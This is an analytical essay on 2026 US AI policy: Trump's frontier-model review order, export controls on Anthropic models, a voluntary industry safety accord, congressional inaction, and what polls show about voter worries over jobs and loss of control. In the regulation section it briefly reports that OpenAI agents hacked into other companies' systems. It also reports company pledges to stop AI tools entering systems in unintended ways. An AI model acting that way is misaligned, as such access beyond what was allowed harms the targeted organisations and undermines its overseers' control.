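Trump also expects AI to produce "unbelievable growth", and there is some evidence for this. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centres and computer equipment has sped up the economy and lifted share prices. But they add that the higher share prices added to the investment accounts of higher-income Americans. Voters who own no shares had less reason to notice the gains.

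The White House's response to the October poll also focused on the economy. According to 商傳媒's summary, an official said the administration's first priority was a thriving economy that gives workers more opportunities and reduces the effects of short-term changes. This partly addresses the concern of the 84% who called AI a threat to workers, but it leaves out how the government would reduce those effects and does not address the fear of losing control of AI.

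"We refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," Trump said in his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

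In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for an AI law, including that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, alongside industry-led standards. It also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

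This approach suits AI with a specific use. A health regulator can probably judge a diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency could. But no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model until someone puts it to a particular use. The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July were not medical or financial products, and it is hard to say which existing regulator should have checked them.

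Trump himself says that a "strong and smart" president is enough of a guardrail, EconoTimes reported. A president can act faster than Congress, but one person's judgement gives developers no rule to follow, and he can change his mind or leave office.

### The June order on access to new models

On 2 June Trump signed a milder version of the order he had withdrawn in May. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out how Executive Order 14409 works:

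1. Officials led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified test of how well a model can hack.
2. They use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can give the government 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

Developers may refuse. Trump also included a sentence saying that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or government clearance of new models.

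Arnold & Porter calls the order "a notable departure" for an administration that had put innovation first. Senator Warner praised the NSA's role in testing but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported. He meant Biden's order, parts of which Trump was now bringing back.

The order is mainly about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift towards security and away from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. The order came with no new money. Even if the testing works well, officials may learn a lot about a model's hacking ability but little about whether people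 could still correct it.

### Two interventions before the rules were ready

Officials had until 1 August to work out the details of the testing. They intervened twice before then.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls these a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, perhaps because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Access returned on 1 July.

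Fable 5 had been out for three days. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives two grounds for the directive: protecting technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards). Both are plausible reasons to act quickly.

Some observers suspected that the administration was acting out of hostility to Anthropic. The two had been feuding over the company's attempt to limit military uses of Claude, and the administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened by the model and thought they were trying to hurt a company they disliked. The timing fits either explanation, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without the government's technical evidence.

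The second, quieter intervention involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly. On 26 June the company instead released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the change "bad news", and OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

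RANE, a risk analysis company, argues that limits like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Trump makes the same argument against regulation, but RANE applies it to his administration's limits. The 12-day delay was short, but OpenAI could not have planned for it because there were no published rules.

### The unpublished testing framework

The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and kept it secret. Keeping the exact hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers or foreign governments who knew them could prepare models to pass or learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who has to be asked, how long a review lasts and how a company can object.

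On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was polite about his efforts but insisted that the framework "must be public". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

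### What the companies promised in September

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. That afternoon he signed an accord on AI safety with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The accord contains four voluntary commitments. News reports in September described three of them clearly, and the fourth, an internal monitoring team, appears in the deadlines that followed in December. Each company would:

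- set up "robust internal controls" on its models
- form an internal team to monitor their safety
- hire an independent external auditor
- have a committee of its board review the auditors' reports.

The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies were responding to the summer's incidents.

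Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Published accounts of the accord mention no qualifications for auditors, no government role in selecting them and no duty to make their findings public. Rugaber and colleagues say auditors would check whether a company's controls work, but The Straits Times says they would check whether the AI systems work as their designers intended, which is much harder to establish.

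The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", adding that their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. A serious accident would hurt the responsible company's business, but only after it had harmed everyone else, and the company's loss might be much smaller. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, made a similar point when he called for legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

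There is evidence that companies will sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In the accord, the signatories also agreed that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

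However, the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to, before the summer's hacking incidents, so renewed promises may not prevent another incident. The administration also has a political reason to go easy on the signatories. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI got lenient terms, but a sceptical voter could reasonably wonder whether it did.

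The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs this group, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

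| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own monitoring team, take on an outside auditor and publish a schedule for building the technical controls |
| January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The dates will make it clear if a company does nothing, but not whether the audits are any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees are due to meet only a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so they may have no completed audit to read. The wording for that meeting is also weak, since the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

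Respondents to the October poll could have known none of this. At most they had heard that the companies had made voluntary promises.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can sell something. Conner accepts that no single step by the administration created one, but he argues that together they did:

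1. Trump set up a review of new models and called it voluntary.
2. Ten days later the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, which showed other developers what could happen to them.
3. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
4. OpenAI launched the model broadly once the administration had agreed.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor. Conner concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

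*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the June order as an involuntary approval system. It was published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. The argument is harder to dismiss as partisan when a liberal think tank and one that favours technological progress both make it.

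The law may explain why the system took this form. The administration would have needed a statute, either existing or new, to make licensing mandatory, as a commentary in Just Security points out, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. A request that companies are afraid to refuse is much harder to challenge because there is no order to take to court.

Conner's case rests on only two episodes within a month, which weakens it. OpenAI released its Astra model in September, but no public account shows whether officials reviewed it first or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. A few improvised interventions may not amount to a standing system. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a looser approach, a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case decisions about individual companies without clear rules. The public evidence fits that description at least as well as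 it fits licensing.

The administration may be doing more than voters know. The poll answer that it had not taken AI risks seriously "at all" is hard to defend on hacking, since it had forced two of the most capable models off the market. "Not seriously enough" is easier to defend, because the June measures dealt with hacking and national security, and the administration has done nothing as forceful about jobs or loss of control.

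Voters also cannot check the hidden part of the record. Conner warns that a president could use this power to favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. He does not claim that either has happened, but under a secret framework, the public might not find out if it did. He wants Congress to keep the power to restrict models but make it temporary and public, and to let courts review its use.

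### Congress

The 54% who faulted Congress have a simpler case, because its record is public and contains no general AI safety law. Members have proposed plenty. Besides the bills from Hawley and Blumenthal and from Sanders and Casar, the main proposals are:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require developers to evaluate certain AI models before they deploy them.
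- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that covers transparency, risk assessment and security tests for frontier models.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the government's power over them.

Warner says the Senate Intelligence Committee has also approved related measures in its annual intelligence bills in each of the past three years. Committee approval is only an early stage, and none of this has produced a general law on testing.

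In the week Reuters published the poll, Congress approved what 商傳媒 called its first bill on investment in China, aimed at semiconductors, AI and other sensitive industries. The bill may affect where American money goes, but it does not require American developers to test their models. Its approval suggests that members of Congress agree on AI more easily when the subject is competition with China, which is also the subject Trump stresses most.

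General AI bills are harder to pass because each side can block the other. Trump opposes a new federal regulator and can veto a bill that creates one, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He needs votes in Congress for a federal law that preempts state AI rules, but such a law is unattractive to members who think those rules are the only real limits on developers. Neither stricter federal rules nor preemption has become law.

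The voluntary measures may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to act, because a member who prefers to wait can point to the accord and say that the companies should have time to carry it out. Conner suggests that the current Congress may also avoid even holding hearings for fear of upsetting the administration.

Before the elections, 商傳媒 reported that no progress was likely until after 3 November. A month after the vote, the main new step was the White House's deadlines for the accord. The Democrats' victory will not change the membership of Congress until January 2027, and Trump will keep his veto after that. The easiest law to pass might be one that makes the accord's commitments binding, since six of the largest companies have accepted them and Trump has signed a text that raises the possibility. Such a law would still have to settle what the accord leaves open, including who chooses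 the auditors and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

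## Whether voters were judging AI policy or judging Trump

Few voters probably followed the export controls, the secret framework and the accord closely. People who know little about a policy often judge it by who is behind it, and by October most voters had a firm opinion of Trump. Some of the 57% may therefore have been expressing dislike of him more than a view about AI.

Trust in government information shows how strong this effect can be. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, measured this trust with the data group USAFacts. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. The agencies may have changed in ways that justified some of these shifts, but the change of president is the simplest explanation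 for the reversal.

Dislike of Trump was also unusually widespread that week. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October, almost the same days as the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Only 30% approved of Trump's performance, and 44% of registered voters saw their midterm vote as a vote against him.

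### Trump's overall rating and the AI question

If voters were only repeating their opinion of Trump, their answers about AI should resemble his overall ratings within each party. The table compares the October results with the August Reuters/Ipsos poll. The last row is an estimate that assumes a third of registered voters were Republicans.

| Group | Disapproved of Trump overall, August | Faulted the administration on AI, October |
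|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 63% | 57% |
| Republicans | 18% | about 33% |
| Democrats and independents combined | about 85% | about 69% |

Overall, about as many voters faulted the administration on AI as disapproved of Trump, but the two shares differed within parties. Republicans were about 15 points more likely to fault the administration on AI than to disapprove of Trump, and everyone else was about 16 points less likely. If overall opinions had not changed since August, at least 15% of Republicans approved of Trump and still thought his administration had taken AI too lightly. Dislike of Trump cannot explain their answers, but they would make up only about 5% of all voters.

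Republican opinion of Trump did change somewhat. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, reported on 23 September that Trump's approval among Republicans had fallen 11 points in a month. If it had fallen as much in the Ipsos series, Republican disapproval would have been about 29% in October, leaving almost no gap. That estimate is probably too high, because Ipsos (2026) found Republican disapproval of only 23% from 6 to 9 November. With the November figure, the gap is ten points, and the margin of error is about 5.5.

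A third of Republicans is not an exceptional level of criticism, either. In August, Ipsos also asked about individual issues:

| Disapproved of Trump's handling of | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 14% | 85% |
| Immigration | 15% | 90% |
| Foreign policy | 21% | 90% |
| The economy | 30% | 92% |
| Cost of living | 39% | 93% |
| Inflation | 43% | 94% |

Republicans evidently distinguish between issues, and their October result for AI falls between those for the economy and the cost of living. Democrats disapproved of almost everything at nearly the same rate, so their criticism on any one subject is much harder to interpret.

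The different wording of the two questions could also have produced the whole pattern. A Republican who admires Trump can still say he should take one problem more seriously, which would raise the Republican figure. A Democrat who disapproves of everything Trump does may not know what he has done about AI, and may have said so if Ipsos offered a "don't know" answer, which would lower the Democratic figure. A fairer test is to ask whether people approve of Trump overall and then, in the same words, whether they approve of him on AI.

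### A survey from an unnamed pollster

A survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September did this, but the one-page results, *Trump and AI* (2026), name neither the pollster nor a sponsor. If the sponsor campaigns on AI, it might have published only the answers that suited it, and without the pollster's name, nobody can ask how it recruited its web panels. The overall ratings look normal, since the 77% approval among Republicans matches what Ipsos found in November. But the pollster weighted the sample by 2024 vote, which would help produce normal ratings even from a poor sample.

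| Likely voters | Approve overall | Approve on AI | Disapprove overall | Disapprove on AI | Not sure on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 19% | 61% | 52% | 29% |
| Republicans | 77% | 40% | 23% | 18% | 42% |
| Independents | 32% | 15% | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| Democrats | 4% | 4% | 95% | 86% | 10% |

Many Republicans had no settled view of Trump's AI policy in mid-September. Their approval of him was 37 points lower on AI than overall, but their disapproval was lower too, because more of them answered "not sure".

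Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump on AI in that survey, but about a third faulted his administration in the Reuters/Ipsos poll less than three weeks later. The wording of the questions is the more likely reason for most of the difference, since it is easier to agree that a government should take a risk more seriously than to disapprove of a president from one's own party. News about AI between the two polls may also have changed some minds.

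Only one in ten Democrats had no opinion, a much smaller share than among Republicans. Democrats are unlikely to have known that much more about AI policy, so some probably based their answers on their low opinion of Trump.

The survey also has some evidence of a real disagreement about policy. Among Republicans, 73% said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but only 28% thought Trump did, while 42% thought he put innovation first. Those who saw the difference had a reason to fault his policy whether or not they liked him. However, the question made people choose between two good things, and some may have chosen safety because the word is appealing.

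### The AP-NORC poll

The AP-NORC poll published on 8 October has a known pollster and a stronger sample. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly sampled AmeriSpeak panel, online and by telephone, from 24 to 28 September. The margin of error was 2.9 points for all adults, and AP-NORC (2026) gives 4.7 for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. The interviews ended the day before Trump signed the accord with AI companies, so the answers cannot be a reaction to it.

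Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% of adults said it was too fast, 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. On Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. His other ratings in the same poll make that result less impressive:

| All adults, 24–28 September | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's overall performance | 31% | 69% |
| Artificial intelligence | 31% | 67% |
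| The economy | 26% | 73% |
| Immigration | 39% | 60% |

Trump's rating on AI was almost identical to his overall rating, as one would expect if people were mainly judging him. This is the best evidence for that explanation, but part of the match may come from how NORC records answers. Only about 2% of adults neither approved nor disapproved of Trump on AI, compared with the 29% of likely voters who chose "not sure" in the September survey. People who have no view on AI but feel they should pick a side will probably answer based on what they think of Trump. The totals could also match if people who approve of Trump but disapprove of his AI policy are offset by people with the opposite views.

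The question about the parties gave a very different result. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

If opinions about AI followed opinions about the president's party, Democrats should have been well ahead on AI. Kiley and colleagues put them eight points ahead among registered voters in the House race. A New York Times/Siena poll also found no Democratic lead on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans were ahead. Democrats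 led by seven points on the economy and immigration, eight on the cost of living and ten on the deficit.

So many people who preferred Democrats in general did not prefer them on AI. That makes party loyalty alone a weak explanation for Trump's poor rating, although voters could still dislike Trump more than they dislike his party. Rothschild also notes that Democrats had no united position on AI, which gave voters little reason to trust them more.

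### The November rating

Reuters/Ipsos asked about Trump's handling of AI again after the elections. According to EconoTimes, which cites The Independent, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, leaving 18% who did neither.

Ipsos conducted at least two polls for Reuters that month. The results from 6–9 November include ratings on seven issues, none of them AI. The AI question may therefore come from the second poll, which Ipsos' *President Trump Approval Rating* (2026) dates to 13–16 November.

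In the earlier November poll, 63% of registered voters disapproved of Trump overall and 36% approved. On AI, disapproval was seven points lower and approval ten points lower, so his net rating (approval minus disapproval) was about the same, at −27 overall and −30 on AI. But nearly a fifth of voters gave no opinion of him on AI, while only 3% of registered voters answered "don't know" on the economy. Most voters who had an opinion on AI seem to have been about as critical of Trump on that issue as they were of him in general.

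Trump's rating on AI may have worsened because his overall rating did, so the trend does not show that voters were reacting to AI policy. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published in mid-September, 57% of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March, and 23% said he had handled it well. Over roughly the same period, disapproval of his overall performance in the AP-NORC series rose from 60% to 69%.

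### Worry about AI without Trump's name

Democrats and Republicans differ much less when a question doesn't mention Trump. In August, the share who disapproved of his performance was 76 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found a similar gap on stricter regulation.

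Democrats were nonetheless more worried about AI itself. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People who think the risks are very serious will expect more from the government, whoever is president. This probably explains some of the difference in how the parties judged the administration.

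Worry about AI may have become more partisan during the year. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the gap was 22 points. Between the two polls, Trump publicly opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him while some Democrats moved the other way. But the two pollsters used different samples and somewhat different wording, so the real change could be much smaller.

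If party loyalty affects how dangerous AI seems, leaving Trump's name out of a question will not completely remove his influence. Even so, more than half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast after Trump had argued against slowing it down.

### The 54% who faulted Congress

The poll also found that 54% of registered voters faulted Congress, which a judgement on Trump alone should not explain. Congress's failure to pass an AI safety law gave them a separate reason to fault it.

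Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so a voter who disliked Trump and his party could have faulted both the administration and Congress without thinking much about either one's record on AI. The most useful missing figure is the share of Republicans who faulted Congress. If it was also about a third, dislike of the Republican Party would not explain their answers well.

General distrust of Washington could also explain the 54%. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans, which suggests party played some part. But 59% also had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly, so the distrust extended beyond politicians.

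One person can hold several of these views at once. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was frustrated that Trump opposed regulation. She also thought Democrats would probably do no better and that people in Washington mostly looked after themselves. A pollster would count her among Trump's critics on AI, but her view combined a clear policy disagreement with a much wider distrust of politicians.

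If Reuters/Ipsos repeats the question after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, the results will partly test whether party loyalty shaped the October answers. As long as no AI law has passed by then, Congress's record on AI will be almost the same under a different party, so a sharp fall in criticism among Democrats and a rise among Republicans would suggest that it did. Voters might also give the new members some time before criticizing them, so the best time to ask would be several months into the year.

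### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A survey experiment could give a clearer answer. The pollster would divide respondents at random into four groups and ask each to consider one imaginary policy:

| | No politician named | Trump named as the author |
|---|---|---|
| Developers promise to hire outside auditors, with no penalty for breaking the promise | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| A law requires outside audits and fines developers that refuse | Group 3 | Group 4 |

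Everyone would then answer whether the policy takes the risks of AI seriously enough. Because each person reads a randomly assigned version, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must come from the text.

If people judge the policy, groups 3 and 4 should be more satisfied than groups 1 and 2, with or without Trump's name. If they judge Trump, his name should make Democrats less satisfied and Republicans more satisfied, while the content of the policy makes little difference. The pollster would have to analyse each party separately, since these opposite reactions could cancel out in the total. People could also be judging both the policy and Trump, and the experiment would show which had the larger effect.

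A sample of 4,500 adults would be large enough. The difference between the two halves that read different policies would have a margin of error of about three points, assuming the same design effect as in the summer polls. Within a party that made up a third of the sample, the margin would be about five points.

Randomizing the question order would also help. Half the respondents could rate Trump's overall performance before the AI question and half after it. If Democrats who rated him first were much more likely to be critical on the AI question than Democrats who rated him afterwards, the order of the October questionnaire might have added to the 57%.

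Ipsos apparently asked the same people about Trump's performance and about AI, so a crosstab of their existing answers would show how many people who approved of Trump still faulted his administration on AI, and how many who disapproved of him did not. It could not show why the other respondents judged Trump and his administration's handling of AI the same way, since a voter may dislike Trump and also have good reasons for thinking he has neglected AI.

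## What voters mean by a threat to jobs and to humanity's future

In the October poll, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers and 62% worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, two of the poll's largest figures. Both questions were broad. Pollsters who asked stricter questions in 2026 got lower figures, sometimes less than half as high, and comparing the questions helps explain what people had in mind.

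### From American workers to one's own household

The June Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 4,531 adults how concerned they were that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions and, separately, that it would put them or someone in their household out of work. In October, Ipsos conducted a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that asked another sample of adults about the risks of AI. ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

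| What people were asked about | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to American workers (October, registered voters) | A threat | 84% |
| AI eliminating jobs in some professions (June, adults) | Very or somewhat concerned | 75% |
| The growth of AI eliminating many jobs (October, adults) | High risk | 65% |
| AI putting me or someone in my household out of work (June, adults) | Very or somewhat concerned | 53% |
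| The same | Very concerned | 27% |

The two June questions can be compared most directly because the same people answered both on the same scale. Concern about a job in the household was 22 points lower than concern about "some professions", so at least 22% of adults were concerned about jobs in general but not about one in their own home.

Those answers are consistent, because AI is a threat to American workers if it threatens some of them, but it threatens a household only if one of those workers lives there. Suppose everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, at random. They should all call it a threat to workers, but most could reasonably expect their own household not to lose a job, since the chance of losing one would be 10% for a household with one earner and 19% for a household with two (1 − 0.9²).

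People also tend to be more hopeful about themselves than about the country. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. The ABC poll found a milder version of this pattern for AI in general. In that poll, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. The figures were 63% and 55% among Democrats, and 58% and 49% among independents. Among Republicans, 51% called AI good for society and 57% called it good for them. One likely reason is that people know their own job from doing it and other people's jobs from the news, which covers layoffs but not the many offices where little has changed.

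In the same poll, the gap between views of AI's effect on society and on respondents themselves was smaller for the most negative answer, with 17% saying AI was extremely bad for society and 15% saying it was extremely bad for them.

Even the 53% may overstate how many people expected someone in their household to lose a job. The Star reported that the worry was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education, which is odd because retired couples have no jobs to lose to AI. Some older people live with working relatives, but others may have been thinking of children who had moved out, or expressing unease about AI. The same article overstated how many people were unworried when it said that 37% did not worry about this at all. In Ipsos' results, only 15% were "not at all concerned", and the other 22% were "not very concerned".

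"Threat" is also a weaker word than "high risk", because a threat can be small, distant or still avoidable. But 65% of adults accepted the stronger wording in the ABC poll, including majorities in every party, age group and income group. So most of the 84% probably meant something fairly serious.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about economic inequality. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it. Many Republicans apparently expect AI to eliminate jobs without making the country more unequal. Perhaps they think new jobs will replace the old ones, or that the losses will fall mainly on well-paid office workers.

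### Layoffs and job gains

The June poll followed a wave of job cuts that companies, including the software company Intuit, had linked to AI. Intuit told its staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its global workforce. The Star interviewed Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had lost her work writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI was partly responsible.

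The job losses in cases like these are real, but they are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Intuit said it wanted to streamline its operations and focus on its main priorities, including AI. A company can cut staff to pay for AI projects long before any AI does their work. It may also cite AI when the real problem is slow sales, because investors prefer that explanation. Schalhoub could only guess why her client no longer needed her.

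The best evidence that AI was not yet destroying jobs on a large scale was the overall job market. The Star noted that many of the announced cuts were at tech firms and that the US economy had posted strong job gains in recent months. Large losses to AI should have slowed or reversed total job growth, unless other employers were hiring unusually fast.

Strong totals and the official unemployment rate can both hide damage to particular groups. The rate counts people who have no job and have recently looked for one. It leaves out a freelancer who has lost most of her clients, and a graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university. A company that stops recruiting junior staff doesn't appear in lists of job cuts either, because it hasn't laid anyone off.

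Entry-level hiring is a better place to look for an early effect. Economists can compare young people in an occupation exposed to AI, such as programming, with older workers in the same occupation and with young people in jobs that AI can't yet do. If only the young programmers fall behind, AI is a plausible cause, but high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom can also hit the newest programmers hardest.

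How widely businesses use AI matters too, because a company can't replace many workers with a tool it has barely adopted. The June poll gives only a rough idea of this because it asked people about themselves, not their employers. In that poll, 40% of adults said the statement "I regularly use Artificial Intelligence" described them at least somewhat well, but only 15% said it described them very or extremely well. Light use would help explain why the damage has been limited so far. It would also mean that good employment figures from early 2026 are weak evidence of what will happen once use becomes heavier.

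College graduates were not clearly more worried than other people about jobs in their households, even though they used AI more (50% to 34%) and the announced job cuts were concentrated in an industry that employs many of them. Education therefore probably doesn't explain the party gap, with 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans concerned about a job in their household. Many people seem to have answered from a general impression of AI rather than from anything they had seen at work.

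The evidence available in June supported the concern, shared by 75% of adults, that AI threatened jobs in some professions, but it did not show that AI was reducing employment across the economy. Voters who called AI a threat to American workers in October were making a forecast, which a few good months of hiring can't refute.

### Worry, high risk and extinction

Agreement falls further when pollsters ask a stricter question about humanity's future. In the ABC poll, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. That is 29 points below the 62% of registered voters who told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried.

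The gap must come mostly from the questions, because sampling can explain little of it. The ABC poll of 2,545 adults, described by Ipsos (2026), apparently used the same panel as the Reuters poll and began four days after it ended. The ABC figure covers all adults, but unregistered adults would have to be extraordinarily unconcerned about extinction to lower the total by that much.

Other surveys have worded the question in still more ways:

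- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about human survival.
- Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll in mid-September.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, from 29 May to 3 June.
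- YouGov asked about technology in general and did not single out AI.

| Poll | Possible event | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Anadolu Agency | AI could destroy humanity | Moderate risk | about two-thirds |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | Worried | 62% |
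| YouGov | A technology will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| ABC News | The growth of AI leads to human extinction | High risk | 33% |
| Jain | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

The verb makes a large difference. Almost anything "could potentially threaten" human survival, so a person can agree to be concerned about that without believing much, whereas agreeing that something "will cause" an outcome means expecting it to happen.

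AI could also endanger humanity's future by helping to start a war, or by leaving people alive but no longer in charge. Someone who fears either outcome can truthfully say they are worried and still see little risk of extinction.

The answer scale probably matters most, because a voter with one fixed belief can answer differently on different scales. A voter who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity is almost certainly worried, which puts her among the 62%. She would probably also call the risk high, which would put her among the 33%, because 10% is a terrible chance for a disaster of that size, even though she would call a 10% chance of rain low. But she would not be among the 27% who say extinction is likely, since she thinks there is a 90% chance it won't happen.

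A voter who puts the chance at 1% could also be worried, and might call the risk moderate or low. Many people may be in that position. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk in the poll that Anadolu Agency reported, twice the share who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The 38% is fairly close to ABC's 33%, so about a third of Americans may hold this fear strongly and another third more mildly.

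YouGov's result is the strangest. Only 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and just 14% were very concerned. AI is a technology, so the share should be at least as high as it is for AI alone. The words "will cause" explain part of the gap. The rest may arise because a question about AI reminds people of rogue agents in the news and films they have seen, while a question about "a technology" may not remind them of anything in particular.

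The ABC poll asked about several risks together, which may have lowered its extinction figure. Extinction can seem far-fetched next to hacking and lost jobs, which most people called high risks.

### What people picture when AI gets out of control

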